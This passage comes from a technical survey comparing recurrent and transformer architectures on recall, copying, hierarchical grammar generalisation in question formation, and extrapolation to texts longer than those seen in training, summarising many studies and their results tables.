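Ordinary language training left most of this capacity unused. Pretrained models were given a passage followed by a second copy of it, and scored on how often they correctly predicted the next token of the copy. For a passage of 2,048 tokens, the transformer was right 95% of the time and DeltaNet 56%. For 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet scored about 50%, hardly better than without seeing the passage first. After further training on copying, it scored 99.8% at that length with the same state size, but its accuracy on text without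 an earlier copy fell from 49% to 22%.

Among the models trained on copying, DeltaNet outperformed the transformer on passages longer than those seen in training, reversing the usual order. Both were trained on passages of up to 4,096 tokens, and the transformer copied perfectly at that length. At 8,192 tokens the transformer fell to 3%, while DeltaNet declined gradually and still scored 62% at 16,384. The transformer used RoPE, which also did badly in Jelassi and colleagues' experiments, so its drop was probably due to unfamiliar positions rather than a lack of memory. DeltaNet's 62% is its accuracy on individual tokens, with the correct earlier tokens supplied at each step. The score would be close to zero if the whole passage had to be correct. Still, the result shows that a recurrent network's copying need not collapse just beyond the training length.

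### Training that rewards recall

Lindqvist and Orvieto suggest that training on ordinary text puts little pressure on a model to learn recall. By a definition like the one in *Zoology*, only 1.7% of the tokens in their data depended on recall. They tried two changes during the last fifth of training: repeating some sentences later in the same text, and giving more weight to tokens that the model predicted much better with a long context than with a short one.

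Together, these changes raised accuracy on document extraction by 18.5 percentage points, averaged over four linear RNNs, and accuracy on questions by 5.2 points. Perplexity on ordinary text rose by 2.0. The best result came from applying both changes throughout the training of KDA, the recurrent layer in Kimi Linear. KDA resembles Gated DeltaNet but lets each part of the key decay at its own rate. With this training, KDA extracted 48.9% of the facts, almost as many as a normally trained transformer (52.1%). The comparison favours KDA, because transformers also improved with the new training.

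The remaining difference depends on the kind of cue. One test changed the answer to a question in the accompanying document to see whether the model would use the document. When the prompt was the original question, the transformer gave the new answer 16% of the time and KDA 14%. When the prompt was the four words just before the answer in the document, the scores were 74% and 60%. Attention's advantage was clearest where a model could match an exact sequence of words, as in the copying construction.

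### Recall in recent linear RNNs

Simple recall tests are now too easy for the newer designs. In *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024), DeltaNet scored 100% on three small tests of recall and copying, though only 36% on another with inexact cues. In Larson's *Constant-Memory Recall* (2026), a DeltaNet variant with a state of 8,192 numbers recalled 32 new pairs almost perfectly, even after more than 1,500 tokens of filler. But keeping a few facts for a long time is easier than storing many, and 32 pairs are far fewer than the state should be able to hold. Larson's transformers never learned the task, so the experiment doesn't show whether DeltaNet uses memory more efficiently than attention.

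Larger states help with harder tests. In *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026), Gated DeltaNet averaged 58% on multi-query recall with a state of 8,192 numbers and 79% with 65,536. These averages include inputs longer than those in training. The model with the larger state was also wider and had more parameters. Mamba-2 averaged only 32% with a state of 16,384 numbers, so the update rule also matters.

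On real documents, recurrent models remain well behind. Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and gave all the recurrent models the same state size. Their Gated DeltaNet-2 design controls erasing and writing separately for each part of the key and value. The table gives accuracy in per cent on documents of up to about 2,000 tokens.

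| Model | Document extraction (FDA) | SQuAD questions | TriviaQA questions | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 14.5 | 32.4 | 58.4 | 26.8 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 18.5 | 32.7 | 59.6 | 28.1 |
| KDA | 14.9 | 35.1 | 58.1 | 28.7 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 20.0 | 36.8 | 61.4 | 29.9 |
| Transformer | 54.8 | 38.7 | 58.1 | 38.1 |

Most of the transformer's lead comes from extraction, while on TriviaQA it trails or ties all four recurrent models. Gated DeltaNet-2 also predicted ordinary text better, with a perplexity on Wikipedia of 15.9 against the transformer's 19.2, so its poor recall doesn't mean it is a weaker model in general.

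Beyond the training length of about 4,000 tokens, the ranking of the models changes again. Hatamizadeh and colleagues hid a number in 8,000 tokens of filler. Gated DeltaNet-2 found it 98% of the time when the filler was repetitive, but only 39% of the time when it was natural text, which puts more competing information into the state. The transformer never found the number in either test, but it was a weak baseline for long contexts, since its accuracy had already dropped to about half at 4,000 tokens.

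The training setup can matter more than the choice among these update rules. KDA averaged 28.7% in the table but 33.8% on the real-world retrieval tests in *Kalman Delta Networks* (2026), a larger gap than between any two recurrent models above. Adding attention to recent tokens raised KDA's score on those tests to 45.1%. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that most hybrids with one full attention layer for every three linear ones recalled about as well as a transformer.

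## Turning statements into questions: which grammar rule is learned from ambiguous data

In most of the earlier experiments, the hardest inputs were longer than those in training. A network may also have to handle inputs that are familiar in length and vocabulary but new in structure. The standard test of this is based on English questions, which linguists have long used to study what children assume about grammar.

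### Two rules for one set of sentences

To turn "my walrus does move" into a question, an English speaker moves the auxiliary verb "does" to the front. Two rules produce this result. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, and the hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. They disagree when the subject contains a clause of its own:

- Statement: the newts who don't fly do see my yak.
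- Hierarchical rule: do the newts who don't fly see my yak?
- Linear rule: don't the newts who fly do see my yak?

Only the hierarchical rule gives correct English. Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear questions of this kind but still follow the hierarchical rule, so they must have an innate bias towards it. Other linguists dispute how rare such questions are.

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, gave neural networks the same problem. A marker at the end of each input indicated whether to copy the statement or turn it into a question. The statements to be copied included every sentence type, but the training questions came only from sentences whose main auxiliary was also the first. In the test, the networks had to form questions from the withheld type, in which another auxiliary comes before the main one. The score is the share of these questions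 that begin with the main auxiliary. Nearly all the networks began their questions with one of the two auxiliaries, so a score near 0% means the network followed the linear rule.

The test measures inductive bias, because both rules are easy to learn from unambiguous data. An ordinary GRU and a tree-structured GRU each learned either rule perfectly when the training questions included examples that fitted only that rule.

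### Recurrent networks with and without trees

Each network in the study had an encoder that read the statement and a decoder that wrote the output. The decoder received the encoder's final state and, in networks with attention, could also use the encoder's earlier states. Location-based attention selects among these states without using their contents, while content-based attention compares their contents with the decoder's state. The table gives the median score over 100 random starts, in per cent. The dash marks a network that failed even on familiar sentence types.

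| Recurrent unit | No attention | Location-based | Content-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RNN | – | 43 | 64 |
| GRU | 1 | 78 | 17 |
| LSTM | 2 | 5 | 1 |

Small design choices with no obvious connection to grammar had large effects, and they interacted. The GRU scored best with location-based attention, but the plain RNN did better with content-based attention. The random initialisation mattered almost as much. Depending on it, the plain RNN with content-based attention scored anywhere from 17% to 90%.

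The GRU and the LSTM may differ partly because the LSTM's unbounded memory cell lets it count words and so keep track of their positions. With location-based attention, limiting the cell's range raised the LSTM's score from 5% to 43%, and removing the GRU's limit lowered its score from 78% to 54%.

A second task showed that the high scores did not reflect a general bias towards hierarchy. The networks had to put sentences such as "my zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense. The hierarchical rule makes the verb agree with its subject, "zebra", which gives "swims", while the linear rule makes it agree with the nearest noun, "yaks", which gives "swim". None of the networks in the table scored above 4%.

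Only one design followed the hierarchical rule on both tasks. Its encoder combined words into phrases according to a parse tree that the researchers supplied, and its decoder built the output as a tree from the top down. It scored 99% on questions and 94% on tense. It also got 69% of the new questions completely right, while the other networks got almost none.

The tree had to be correct and guide the computation. Scores fell to 5% and 7% with trees that always branched to the right. An ordinary GRU given the correct tree as brackets in the text scored 35% on questions and 0% on tense. McCoy and colleagues concluded that human-like generalisation may require syntactic structure in the architecture, at least when a network learns from text alone.

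### Transformers and training time

At first, transformers seemed to have an even stronger bias towards linear rules. In *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, Petty and Frank (2021) compared three-layer transformers with one-layer LSTMs and GRUs, with ten random starts for each. The transformers' median score on questions was 0.03%, with almost no variation between starts, while GRUs with one kind of content-based attention reached 32.9%. All the architectures followed linear rules on tense and on a third task, inserting "not" into a sentence.

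A fourth task was to work out who "himself" refers to in sentences such as "The boy by the king sees himself". LSTMs without attention correctly chose the boy in a median of 65.8% of cases, whereas Transformers and GRUs mostly chose the king, the noun nearest the verb.

Petty and Frank used early stopping, which ends training when accuracy on held-out sentences of the familiar types stops improving. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained for 300,000 steps, even though the training loss levelled off after about 10,000. Over ten random starts, the average score on questions rose from just under 40% at the point of early stopping to just under 90% at the end, and the average score on tense rose from just under 50% to just under 80%. Transformers with an intermediate number of layers succeeded far more often than those with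 two or ten.

Training time cannot explain the whole change, because at the point of early stopping these transformers already scored far above the 0.03% that Petty and Frank found.

### Predicting the statement as well as the question

Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, noticed another difference between the two studies. Petty and Frank trained their transformers to produce the output from a given statement. Murty and colleagues trained theirs as language models, which predict every token, including the words of the statement. For "my walrus does move the dogs that do wait" and its question, a language model is trained to predict all 21 tokens, while a model like Petty and Frank's is trained to predict only the last ten.

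Ahuja and colleagues compared five training objectives on five tasks, with five random starts each and the same length of training for every objective. Only language modelling led to high scores on all the tasks. Its average on English questions was 76%, with some runs reaching 100% and others scoring much lower.

The cleanest comparison keeps the same network and causal mask and changes only the loss, which no longer includes the statement's tokens. With this objective, the best average on English questions was 60%, from a 12-layer network that was perfect in three of its five runs. On German questions and on turning active sentences into passive ones, the objective did as well as full language modelling. The choice of objective therefore matters, but its effect depends on the task and the network's depth.

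Two-layer GRUs behaved like transformers. They learned the hierarchical rule for questions when trained as language models, but not when trained only to produce the output. On this test, the training objective seems to matter more than the choice between recurrence and attention.

Ahuja and colleagues suggest that predicting whole sentences favours the hierarchical rule because a language model also has to predict which noun each verb agrees with, and a hierarchical grammar may describe all these dependencies more compactly. On this account, "move the first auxiliary" is simpler only if one considers question formation alone. They tested this on a simpler task, choosing the right form of a verb, by writing grammars for the training data. They scored each grammar for simplicity, based on its number of rules and categories, and for how well it fitted the data. Both scores are logarithms of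 probabilities, so they can be added, and totals closer to zero are better.

| Grammar | Simplicity, 120 sentence types | Fit, 120 types | Total, 120 types | Total, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −203 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −220 |
| Any word category may follow any other | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −172 |
| List of memorised sentence types | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −311 |

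With 120 types of sentence, the linear grammar fits the data slightly better but needs many more rules, so the hierarchical grammar scores best on fit and simplicity combined. With 12 types, neither of these two grammars scores best. Accordingly, transformers trained on 120 types followed the hierarchical rule almost perfectly, and those trained on 12 favoured neither rule. Having fewer rules is a different kind of simplicity from the low sensitivity that transformers favour on binary strings. The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from one task and hand-written grammars.

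### Which sentences decide the rule

The two rules can also coexist in one network. Ahuja and colleagues took a transformer that scored 30% on questions partway through training and switched off selected attention heads. Removing one set of heads left a subnetwork that scored 100%, and removing another left one that scored 0% but still handled the familiar sentence types. They used a hundred of the withheld sentences to choose the heads, but they found neither rule when they applied the same procedure to untrained networks. Both subnetworks were still present at the end of training. When the training data included 10,000 examples that fitted only the hierarchical rule, they found no linear subnetwork.

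The rule a model finally learns depends heavily on sentences that seem irrelevant to the task. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, kept all the ambiguous questions and varied only the statements to be copied. They trained six-layer transformer language models from 50 random starts on each version. In some statements, a clause interrupts the main clause, as in "the newts who don't fly do see my yak". None of the 50 runs learned the hierarchical rule when the copied statements included no sentences of this kind, but most did when every copied statement was one.

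In such a statement, the nearest noun or verb does not reliably predict the form of the main verb, so a language model benefits from tracking the sentence's structure. This may also explain why the training objective matters, since a model trained only on the output can copy the verb from the input without identifying which noun it agrees with.

The mixture of statements also explains much of the variation between random starts. When Qin and colleagues mixed interrupted and uninterrupted statements, accuracy on the new questions often rose and fell during training, while accuracy on familiar types stayed perfect. Runs that stabilised ended at either 100% or 0%. An average of 75% can therefore come from runs that learned different rules, and five or ten runs give only a rough estimate of how often models learn each rule.

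*Coloring the Blank Slate* (2022) also locates the bias in the data. It reports that pretraining on ordinary text gives encoder-decoder models a bias towards hierarchical rules. The early failures therefore provide little evidence about today's large language models, because they occurred in small networks trained from scratch on artificial sentences.

Architecture can still help when the data and training are limited. DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, added stacks to transformers, plain RNNs and LSTMs. One kind of stack resembles the Stack-RNN's, described earlier. The other tracks many possible sequences of pushes and pops at once, which amounts to considering several parses of a sentence. Transformers with the second kind generalised best on several tasks. Unlike the tree-structured GRU, the stack-augmented networks received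 no parse trees, but one of them still got 32% of the new questions completely right. Earlier networks without parse trees had typically got none completely right.

### Learning from one to four examples

Another way to expose a network's bias is to give it almost no data. In *What they do when in doubt*, Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020) trained encoder-decoder networks on one to four examples in most of their tasks, using 100 random starts.

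In one task, the only training example paired 40 a's with 40 b's. A network could learn from this to write one b for each a, or to always write 40 b's. On inputs of 30 to 50 a's, every LSTM without attention wrote one b for each a, while more than 97% of the transformers always wrote 40. But when the training example had only ten a's, none of these LSTMs counted perfectly.

Another task trained models on a single example with twice as many b's as a's. When the example mapped 10 a's to 20 b's, 95% of the LSTMs without attention learned to add ten. When it mapped 20 a's to 40 b's, 94% learned to double. Transformers again repeated the memorised output. LSTMs therefore tend to count, even when memorising would fit the training example equally well.

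The order reversed on a task meant to test hierarchy. The four training examples had the form aaaabaaaa → b, so the answer was both the middle and the fifth symbol. On inputs of other lengths, 69% of the transformers always gave the middle symbol, compared with 30% of the LSTMs with attention and 5% of those without. No transformer or LSTM consistently gave the fifth symbol.

Kharitonov and Chaabouni interpret the middle symbol as the centre of a nested structure. But a network could get the same answers by outputting whichever symbol differs from the rest, or the repeated symbol if none differs. That rule needs no hierarchy and suits attention well, so the result doesn't contradict the transformers' failure on questions.

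The dropout rate also affected which rule the networks learned. Kharitonov and Chaabouni used a rate of 50%, whereas McCoy and colleagues used 10%. Kharitonov and Chaabouni found that their own networks shifted towards the linear rule at low rates, and they think this explains why the two studies disagree.

### Passing on an LSTM's bias

If a network's bias affects the solution it learns, another network might acquire that solution by imitating the first. *Transferring Inductive Biases through Knowledge Distillation* (Abnar, Dehghani and Zuidema, 2020) tested this with distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's output probabilities. The task was to decide whether the next verb in a real English sentence should be singular or plural. Some sentences contained distracting nouns, such as "cabinet" in "the keys to the cabinet".

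They distinguish three sources of bias in an LSTM: it reads tokens in order, it must compress the past into a state, and it applies the same function repeatedly. To separate these, they gave transformers a causal mask, which imposes order, then also made all the layers share their weights, which adds repetition. The first column of results averages accuracy over groups of sentences with different numbers of distracting nouns. The others give accuracy over all sentences, in per cent.

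| Network | With distractors, no teacher | All sentences, no teacher | Teacher of the same kind | LSTM teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 71.7 | 95.4 | 95.6 | 96.0 |
| With causal mask | 74.2 | 96.4 | 96.3 | 97.2 |
| With mask and shared layers | 80.6 | 96.9 | 96.9 | 97.5 |
| LSTM | 92.8 | 97.7 | 97.6 | 97.6 |

Accuracy rises with each recurrent feature, and on the harder sentences it rises most with the move to the LSTM. An LSTM teacher improved all three transformers, while a teacher of the student's own kind made almost no difference, so the gain doesn't come from distillation alone. The students' internal representations also became more like the LSTM's. The ordinary transformer closed about a quarter of the gap to the LSTM, and the version with both recurrent features closed about 70% of its smaller gap.

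The training objective mattered here too. When Abnar and colleagues trained the networks as language models, the LSTM's lead on sentences with distractors shrank from 21 percentage points to 2 (94.0% against 91.9%).

The test sentences came from the same source as the training sentences, so these results show better learning of a hard pattern rather than extrapolation. A second experiment, with image networks, did test new conditions. A fully connected network recognised 37% of handwritten digits that had been shifted across the image. With a convolutional network as its teacher, it recognised 51%, still far below the 98% that convolutional networks achieved. Distillation can pass on part of the benefit of an architecture's bias, without giving the student that architecture.

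### Prompts that break one rule

Most of these studies predate the linear RNNs now in use. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) included Mamba and xLSTM in a different test of ambiguous rules. Every training string obeyed two rules. For example, a string in aⁿbⁿ has equal numbers of a's and b's, and all the a's come first. The prompt bbaab already breaks the second rule, but a model can still satisfy the first by adding one a. The table shows the percentage of the time each model kept the unbroken rule, averaged over five random starts.

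| Training strings | Rule to keep | Chance | LSTM | xLSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b, then any mix with an even number of a's | even number of a's | 50 | 86 | 68 | 59 | 45 |
| b's, then an even number of a's | even number of a's | 50 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 7 |
| aⁿbⁿ | equal numbers | 15 | 38 | 44 | 30 | 66 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | equal numbers | 0.3 | 7 | 12 | 10 | 19 |
| Two kinds of bracket, nested | square brackets nested | 13 | 54 | 69 | 64 | 98 |
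| Two kinds of bracket, paired in any order | square brackets paired | 13 | 100 | 77 | 68 | 98 |

The first two rows, whose languages both depend on parity, are weak evidence of how transformers extrapolate, because transformers also did badly there on ordinary prompts, which broke no rule. Mamba and xLSTM likewise had trouble with ordinary prompts in the two bracket languages. The fairest comparisons are aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ, where all four architectures were perfect on ordinary prompts.

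The transformer led on both, but its lead over xLSTM on aⁿbⁿ is uncertain because each model had only five runs, with a standard deviation between runs of 16 points for the transformer and 25 for xLSTM. The transformer may have led because attention can compare the numbers of a's and b's regardless of their order. A recurrent network may instead learn to count up through the a's and down through the b's, and it was never trained on strings where an a follows a b.

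Mészáros and colleagues attribute the result to simplicity. During training on aⁿbⁿ, their transformer first learned the easier rule, which is to put the a's before the b's, and only later learned to produce equal numbers of each.

No published work seems to test linear RNNs or hybrids on question formation, and the nearest evidence comes from artificial tasks with a tree structure. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025), models had to recall which symbol was the parent of another in strings generated by a grammar. Mamba generalised, but less well than attention and with more signs of memorisation. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), however, Mamba generalised better than a transformer on nested brackets. Its advantage was about the same with two, three or four types of bracket, which suggests that the transformer had difficulty with the length of the strings rather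 than their structure.

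## Reading text longer than any seen in training

Recurrent language models can process text of any length, but many predict it much worse soon after it exceeds their training length. A model trained on passages of 2,048 tokens could avoid this by using only the latest 2,048 tokens, but a recurrent model has no simple way to ignore earlier tokens because its state mixes together everything it has read.

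### States that training never produced

In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) propose the "unexplored states hypothesis". Training normally starts every passage from a state of zeros, so the model learns to predict only from states that arise within 2,048 tokens of that start. On longer text, the state can drift outside that range, where the model may perform badly.

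In the official Mamba-2 model with 130 million parameters, the spread of the state's values almost doubled between token 2,048 and token 8,192. Only some heads in some layers caused this drift. Training on longer passages reduced the problem, though larger models needed longer passages. More training made it worse. An 85-million-parameter Mamba-2 trained on passages of 1,024 tokens handled longer text well at first, and began to fail only after roughly 13 billion tokens of training, 7.5 times the amount that a standard rule recommends for its size.

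Buitrago Ruiz and Gu also measured how much the distant past affects a prediction. They compared the model's next-token probabilities given the whole text with those given only the later part. Their measure is half the sum of the absolute differences, so it runs from 0 (no effect) to 1. In the Mamba-2 model with 1.3 billion parameters, the first few tokens had a large effect on predictions 8,000 tokens later, although in ordinary text they should hardly matter at that distance.

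If unfamiliar states cause the failure, training on short passages should be enough as long as some of them start from realistic states. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu tested this by training the official Mamba-2 models for 100 more steps, about 0.02% of the original training, with four kinds of starting state:

| Starting state | 370 million parameters | 780 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise of a fixed size | slightly better | no help | no help |
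| Noise with the mean and variance of real final states | much better | much better | no help |
| Final state from a different text | works to 32,000 tokens | works to 32,000 | works to 32,000 |
| Final state from the previous part of the same text | works to 32,000 | works to 32,000 | works to 32,000 |

The models extrapolated better when their starting states were closer to real ones. States from the same text and from unrelated texts worked equally well, so the models did not need to learn from continuous long texts. Passing on states from other texts for 500 steps, or 0.1% of the original training, extended the range from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens. Afterwards, the smallest model's state was larger than before at almost every position but no longer changed much beyond the training length, so large states are harmless if the model has been trained on them.

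The models also improved on tasks that require distant information. After fine-tuning on passages of 2,048 tokens with fitted noise, the 780-million-parameter model found a five-digit passkey in 256,000 tokens of filler every time. The gain on copying was smaller. A small Mamba-2 trained on strings of 50 to 100 tokens copied 27% of the tokens correctly in strings of 300 tokens, and 47% when it was trained with passed states.

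### Too much memory for short texts

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stuffed Mamba*, attribute the same failure to the size of the state. If the state can hold everything in a training passage, the model can predict well without learning to forget. On a longer text, the model keeps adding to the state, and the stored items interfere with each other until the model can't retrieve even recent ones. In their tests, most Mamba-2 models found a passkey almost perfectly within 8,000 tokens but did poorly beyond 16,000, even when the passkey was near the end of the text.

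Some heads barely forgot. In one layer of the 370-million-parameter model, three of the first eight heads still held the first token at over 99.7% of its original strength after 8,000 tokens. Chen and colleagues then made the model forget more, without any training, by multiplying the state by an extra 0.9999 at each token and weakening each new write by a quarter. The extra factor leaves 45% of an old item after 8,000 tokens and 4% after 32,000. Predictions improved on long texts but got slightly worse on short ones. Subtracting the contribution of everything before a recent window also helped.

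To find out how long training passages must be for a model to learn to forget, the researchers trained Mamba-2 models of several sizes on passages of up to 256,000 tokens. They counted a model as having learned to forget if its loss over a million tokens never exceeded twice its highest loss within the training length. The required length grew linearly with the size of the state, by about 5,200 tokens for each additional million numbers. For the 370-million-parameter model, whose state has 12.6 million numbers, the required length is roughly 60,000 tokens.

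The longest text in which a model could find a passkey grew exponentially with the state's size, and reached 256,000 tokens for the same model. Chen and colleagues expected this difference because repetitive filler adds hardly any information as it gets longer.

(The two studies disagree about a basic fact. Chen and colleagues give the official models' training length as 8,000 tokens, and Buitrago Ruiz and Gu as 2,048. Gu is one of Mamba-2's designers, so 2,048 is probably right. This changes how far beyond training the original models worked, but not the relation between state size and the length needed, which comes from new training runs.)

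Both explanations attribute the failure to training passages that are too short for the model, and both fit the finding that extra training makes extrapolation worse. Both also fit the success of forced forgetting, which reduces interference and brings the state closer to those seen in training. They differ on whether a model must be trained on more text than its state can hold. When states were passed from one passage to the next, 2,048-token passages were enough for a model that should require 60,000. This seems to show that the longer text is unnecessary, but the method resets the state only one time in ten, so a starting state contains traces of nine earlier passages on average and the model does get practice with fuller states.

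Fitted noise is better evidence for unexplored states, because it contains no text and still helped two of the three models. Chen and colleagues found further evidence for them when they gave Mamba-2 a text consisting only of line breaks. The text contained almost nothing to remember, but the variance of some heads still exploded beyond the training length. However, noise can interfere with retrieval just as old text does, so training with it may also teach a model to forget.

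A more decisive experiment would use two texts to separate drift from overload. The first would be long and repetitive, so that the state drifts but has little to store. The second would be no longer than the training passages but would contain more facts than the state can hold. Prediction errors on the first text would favour the explanation that the state drifts into regions unexplored in training, and a general breakdown on the second would favour overload. *Probing Length Generalization in Mamba via Image Reconstruction* (2026) lists these and other explanations and concludes that the causes remain unclear.

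### When short sequences are enough

A simpler question is why a network trained only on short sequences should ever work on long ones. Cohen-Karlik, Ben David and colleagues (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Temporal Extrapolation*, study a linear RNN with fixed matrices:

sₜ₊₁ = Asₜ + Bxₜ₊₁, yₜ = Csₜ

An input from j steps ago contributes to the output with weight CAʲB. The sequence CB, CAB, CA²B and so on therefore describes the network completely, but training on sequences of length k constrains only the first k terms.

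Suppose the correct output is the latest input, so that an input of 1 followed by zeros should produce 1, 0, 0, 0 and so on. A network could have a state with five places in a ring. Each input enters at the first place, everything moves one place per step, and the output is whatever is at the first place. The output is correct for sequences of up to five inputs. At the sixth, the first input returns to the first place and corrupts the output.

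If k is greater than the number of entries in the state, such a solution is impossible and any perfect fit extrapolates. For larger states, Cohen-Karlik and colleagues prove that gradient descent avoids these solutions if A starts out symmetric, B starts out equal to the transpose of C, k is at least 3 and the loss reaches zero. Gradient descent preserves both symmetries, so the weight for an input two steps back is

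CA²B = Σ uᵢ²λᵢ²

where λᵢ is an eigenvalue of A and uᵢ measures how strongly the input and output connect to it. A sum of squares can be zero only if every term is zero. All the later weights contain the same products uᵢλᵢ, so they are zero as well.

A model can have a very small loss on short sequences and still make large errors on longer ones. If uᵢ² is 0.001 and λᵢ is 2, the first three errors are 0.001, 0.002 and 0.004, but the error grows to about 1 after ten steps and about 1,000 after twenty.

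*Learning Low Dimensional State Spaces with Overparameterized Recurrent Neural Nets* (Cohen-Karlik, Menuhin-Gruman et al., 2022) extends the result to tasks that require memory. The training data come from a "teacher", a linear RNN whose state has m entries. If k is greater than 2m, and both networks have the same symmetries as before, a learner that reaches zero loss matches the teacher at every length, however large its own state is. The proof treats the weights CAʲB as moments of a probability distribution over eigenvalues. When m is 1, for example, the teacher has a single eigenvalue a, so the learner's eigenvalues must have mean a and mean square a². Their variance is therefore zero, and every eigenvalue that affects the output equals a.

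In experiments with a teacher whose state had five entries (m = 5) and a learner whose state had 40, the error on long sequences dropped once the training length passed 2m, or ten, as predicted. The same 2m threshold appeared with a different teacher, ordinary initialisation and a standard optimiser. GRUs also had a threshold, at about 4m.

The proof in this second paper assumes infinitely small training steps, but step size matters. Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization*, trained a linear RNN on sequences of 4, 8 or 16 steps, with a state large enough to store each sequence in full. All perfect solutions therefore behave identically within the training length. At low learning rates, the network stayed close to the best possible predictor over 10,000 steps. At higher rates, the curvature of the loss hovered around the largest value at which gradient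 descent is stable, and every such run failed on long sequences. The highest rates generally did worst because they led to larger eigenvalues, which made errors grow faster.

Kamber and Parhi present this as a challenge to the unexplored states hypothesis, since training length alone did not decide the outcome. The two ideas are compatible, however, because training on short sequences leaves the behaviour on long ones open, and the learning rate helps determine which solution the network reaches. The training data also matter. In *The Implicit Bias of Structured State Space Models Can Be Poisoned*, Slutzky and Alexander (2024) prove that adding certain examples to the training set, even correctly labelled ones, can destroy the bias towards good solutions.

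A state can also grow out of control when no eigenvalue exceeds 1. *KDA+* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports this in Gated DeltaNet-2, which looks up old content with a modified key but erases it along the original one. The resulting matrix might have rows (½, 0) and (−½, 1). Its eigenvalues are ½ and 1, but it turns (1, −1) into (½, −1½), which is 12% longer. Over many tokens such increases can multiply, even if the model writes nothing new. In training on sequences of 64,000 tokens, three of eight runs from scratch broke down numerically. Another run finished normally although its state had contained numbers above 10³⁶, so the training loss showed little sign of the problem.

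### Rotary encodings, ALiBi and context extension

Transformers have no state that can drift, but when they use RoPE, longer texts produce the unfamiliar angles that Lévy and colleagues traced to RoPE's slowest rotations. A common version rotates 64 pairs of entries in each query and key. The fastest pair turns 57° per token, or about 650 full turns over 4,096 tokens. The slowest turns only 27° over the same distance, but reaches 108° at 16,384 tokens.

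Context-extension methods change the angles instead. In 2023, Shouyuan Chen and colleagues proposed position interpolation, which divides all position numbers by a constant. Dividing by four fits 16,384 tokens into the range seen in training, but the fastest pair then turns only 14° between neighbouring tokens instead of 57°, so the model needs some further training. YaRN, which Bowen Peng and colleagues introduced the same year, slows the slow rotations and leaves the fast ones unchanged, so neighbouring tokens remain easy to tell apart.

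ALiBi lowers attention scores in proportion to distance instead of using angles, and the rate differs in each head. With eight heads, the rates run from 1/2 to 1/256 per token. At the lowest rate, the score of a token 2,560 positions back falls by 10, which divides its weight by about 22,000. At the highest rate, a token only 20 positions back is reduced by the same amount. Predictions can therefore stay stable as the text gets longer, but mostly because distant tokens hardly affect them.

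Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) show in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* that transformers, like recurrent models, extrapolate worse after long training, so new angles and the dilution of attention over more tokens are not the whole problem. They trained a 400-million-parameter transformer on 2,000-token texts, using a positional encoding known to extrapolate well. With weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights slightly, performance on longer texts peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then collapsed. Without weight decay, the peak came at 44,000 steps and was 55% higher on RULER, a set of long-context tasks, but the score had almost halved by the end of training.

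Dropout reduced the damage, especially when applied directly before each layer's first matrix multiplication. Vasylenko and colleagues also modified SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter transformer trained on 4,000-token texts. They limited its rotary layers to the latest 4,000 tokens, which prevented unfamiliar angles, and let its other layers, which have no positional encoding, attend to the whole text. After another billion tokens of training with dropout, still on 4,000-token texts, the model found a hidden item with perfect accuracy in texts 64 times as long. Dropout also increased Mamba-2's usable length at least fourfold. An explanation based only on the recurrent state would not predict that the same remedy works for both architectures. Both may overfit to the length of their training texts.

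Developers of large models usually train on short texts first and then on longer ones, rather than relying on extrapolation. The longer texts expose the model directly to the new positions or states.

### Perplexity and the use of distant text

Most studies of long texts report perplexity, which can stay steady even if the model forgets everything further back than its training length. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu's definition of length generalisation requires only that predictions at later positions be at least as good as the best ones within the training length, so a model that uses just the latest 2,048 tokens could satisfy it. They ran the passkey and other long-context tasks for this reason.

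Perplexity is also insensitive to rare failures. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on text more than 4,000 tokens back, and a model without access to that text gives the right token a probability of 1% instead of 90%. The average loss rises by 0.0045, which raises perplexity from 10 to 10.05.

Recent perplexity measurements conflict, partly because they are averaged differently. *Mamba-3* reports that its model extrapolates well at 1.5 billion parameters, while Mamba-2 gets worse on longer texts. Kamber and Parhi found that all three generations of Mamba deteriorate beyond 2,048 tokens. They used different texts and measured perplexity separately at each position, which reveals late errors that an average over the whole text can hide.

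*OSDN* (2026) contains a clear example of such hidden errors. A DeltaNet trained on documents of at most 4,000 tokens had an average perplexity of 20.8 on 20,000-token blocks from books, but its perplexity varied with position. It fell from 21.8 in the first 2,000 tokens to 20.1 between tokens 4,000 and 6,000, then rose steadily to 21.8 in the last 2,000. The model therefore predicted the end of a block no better than the beginning, where it had little context. Linear RNNs with decay deteriorated less.

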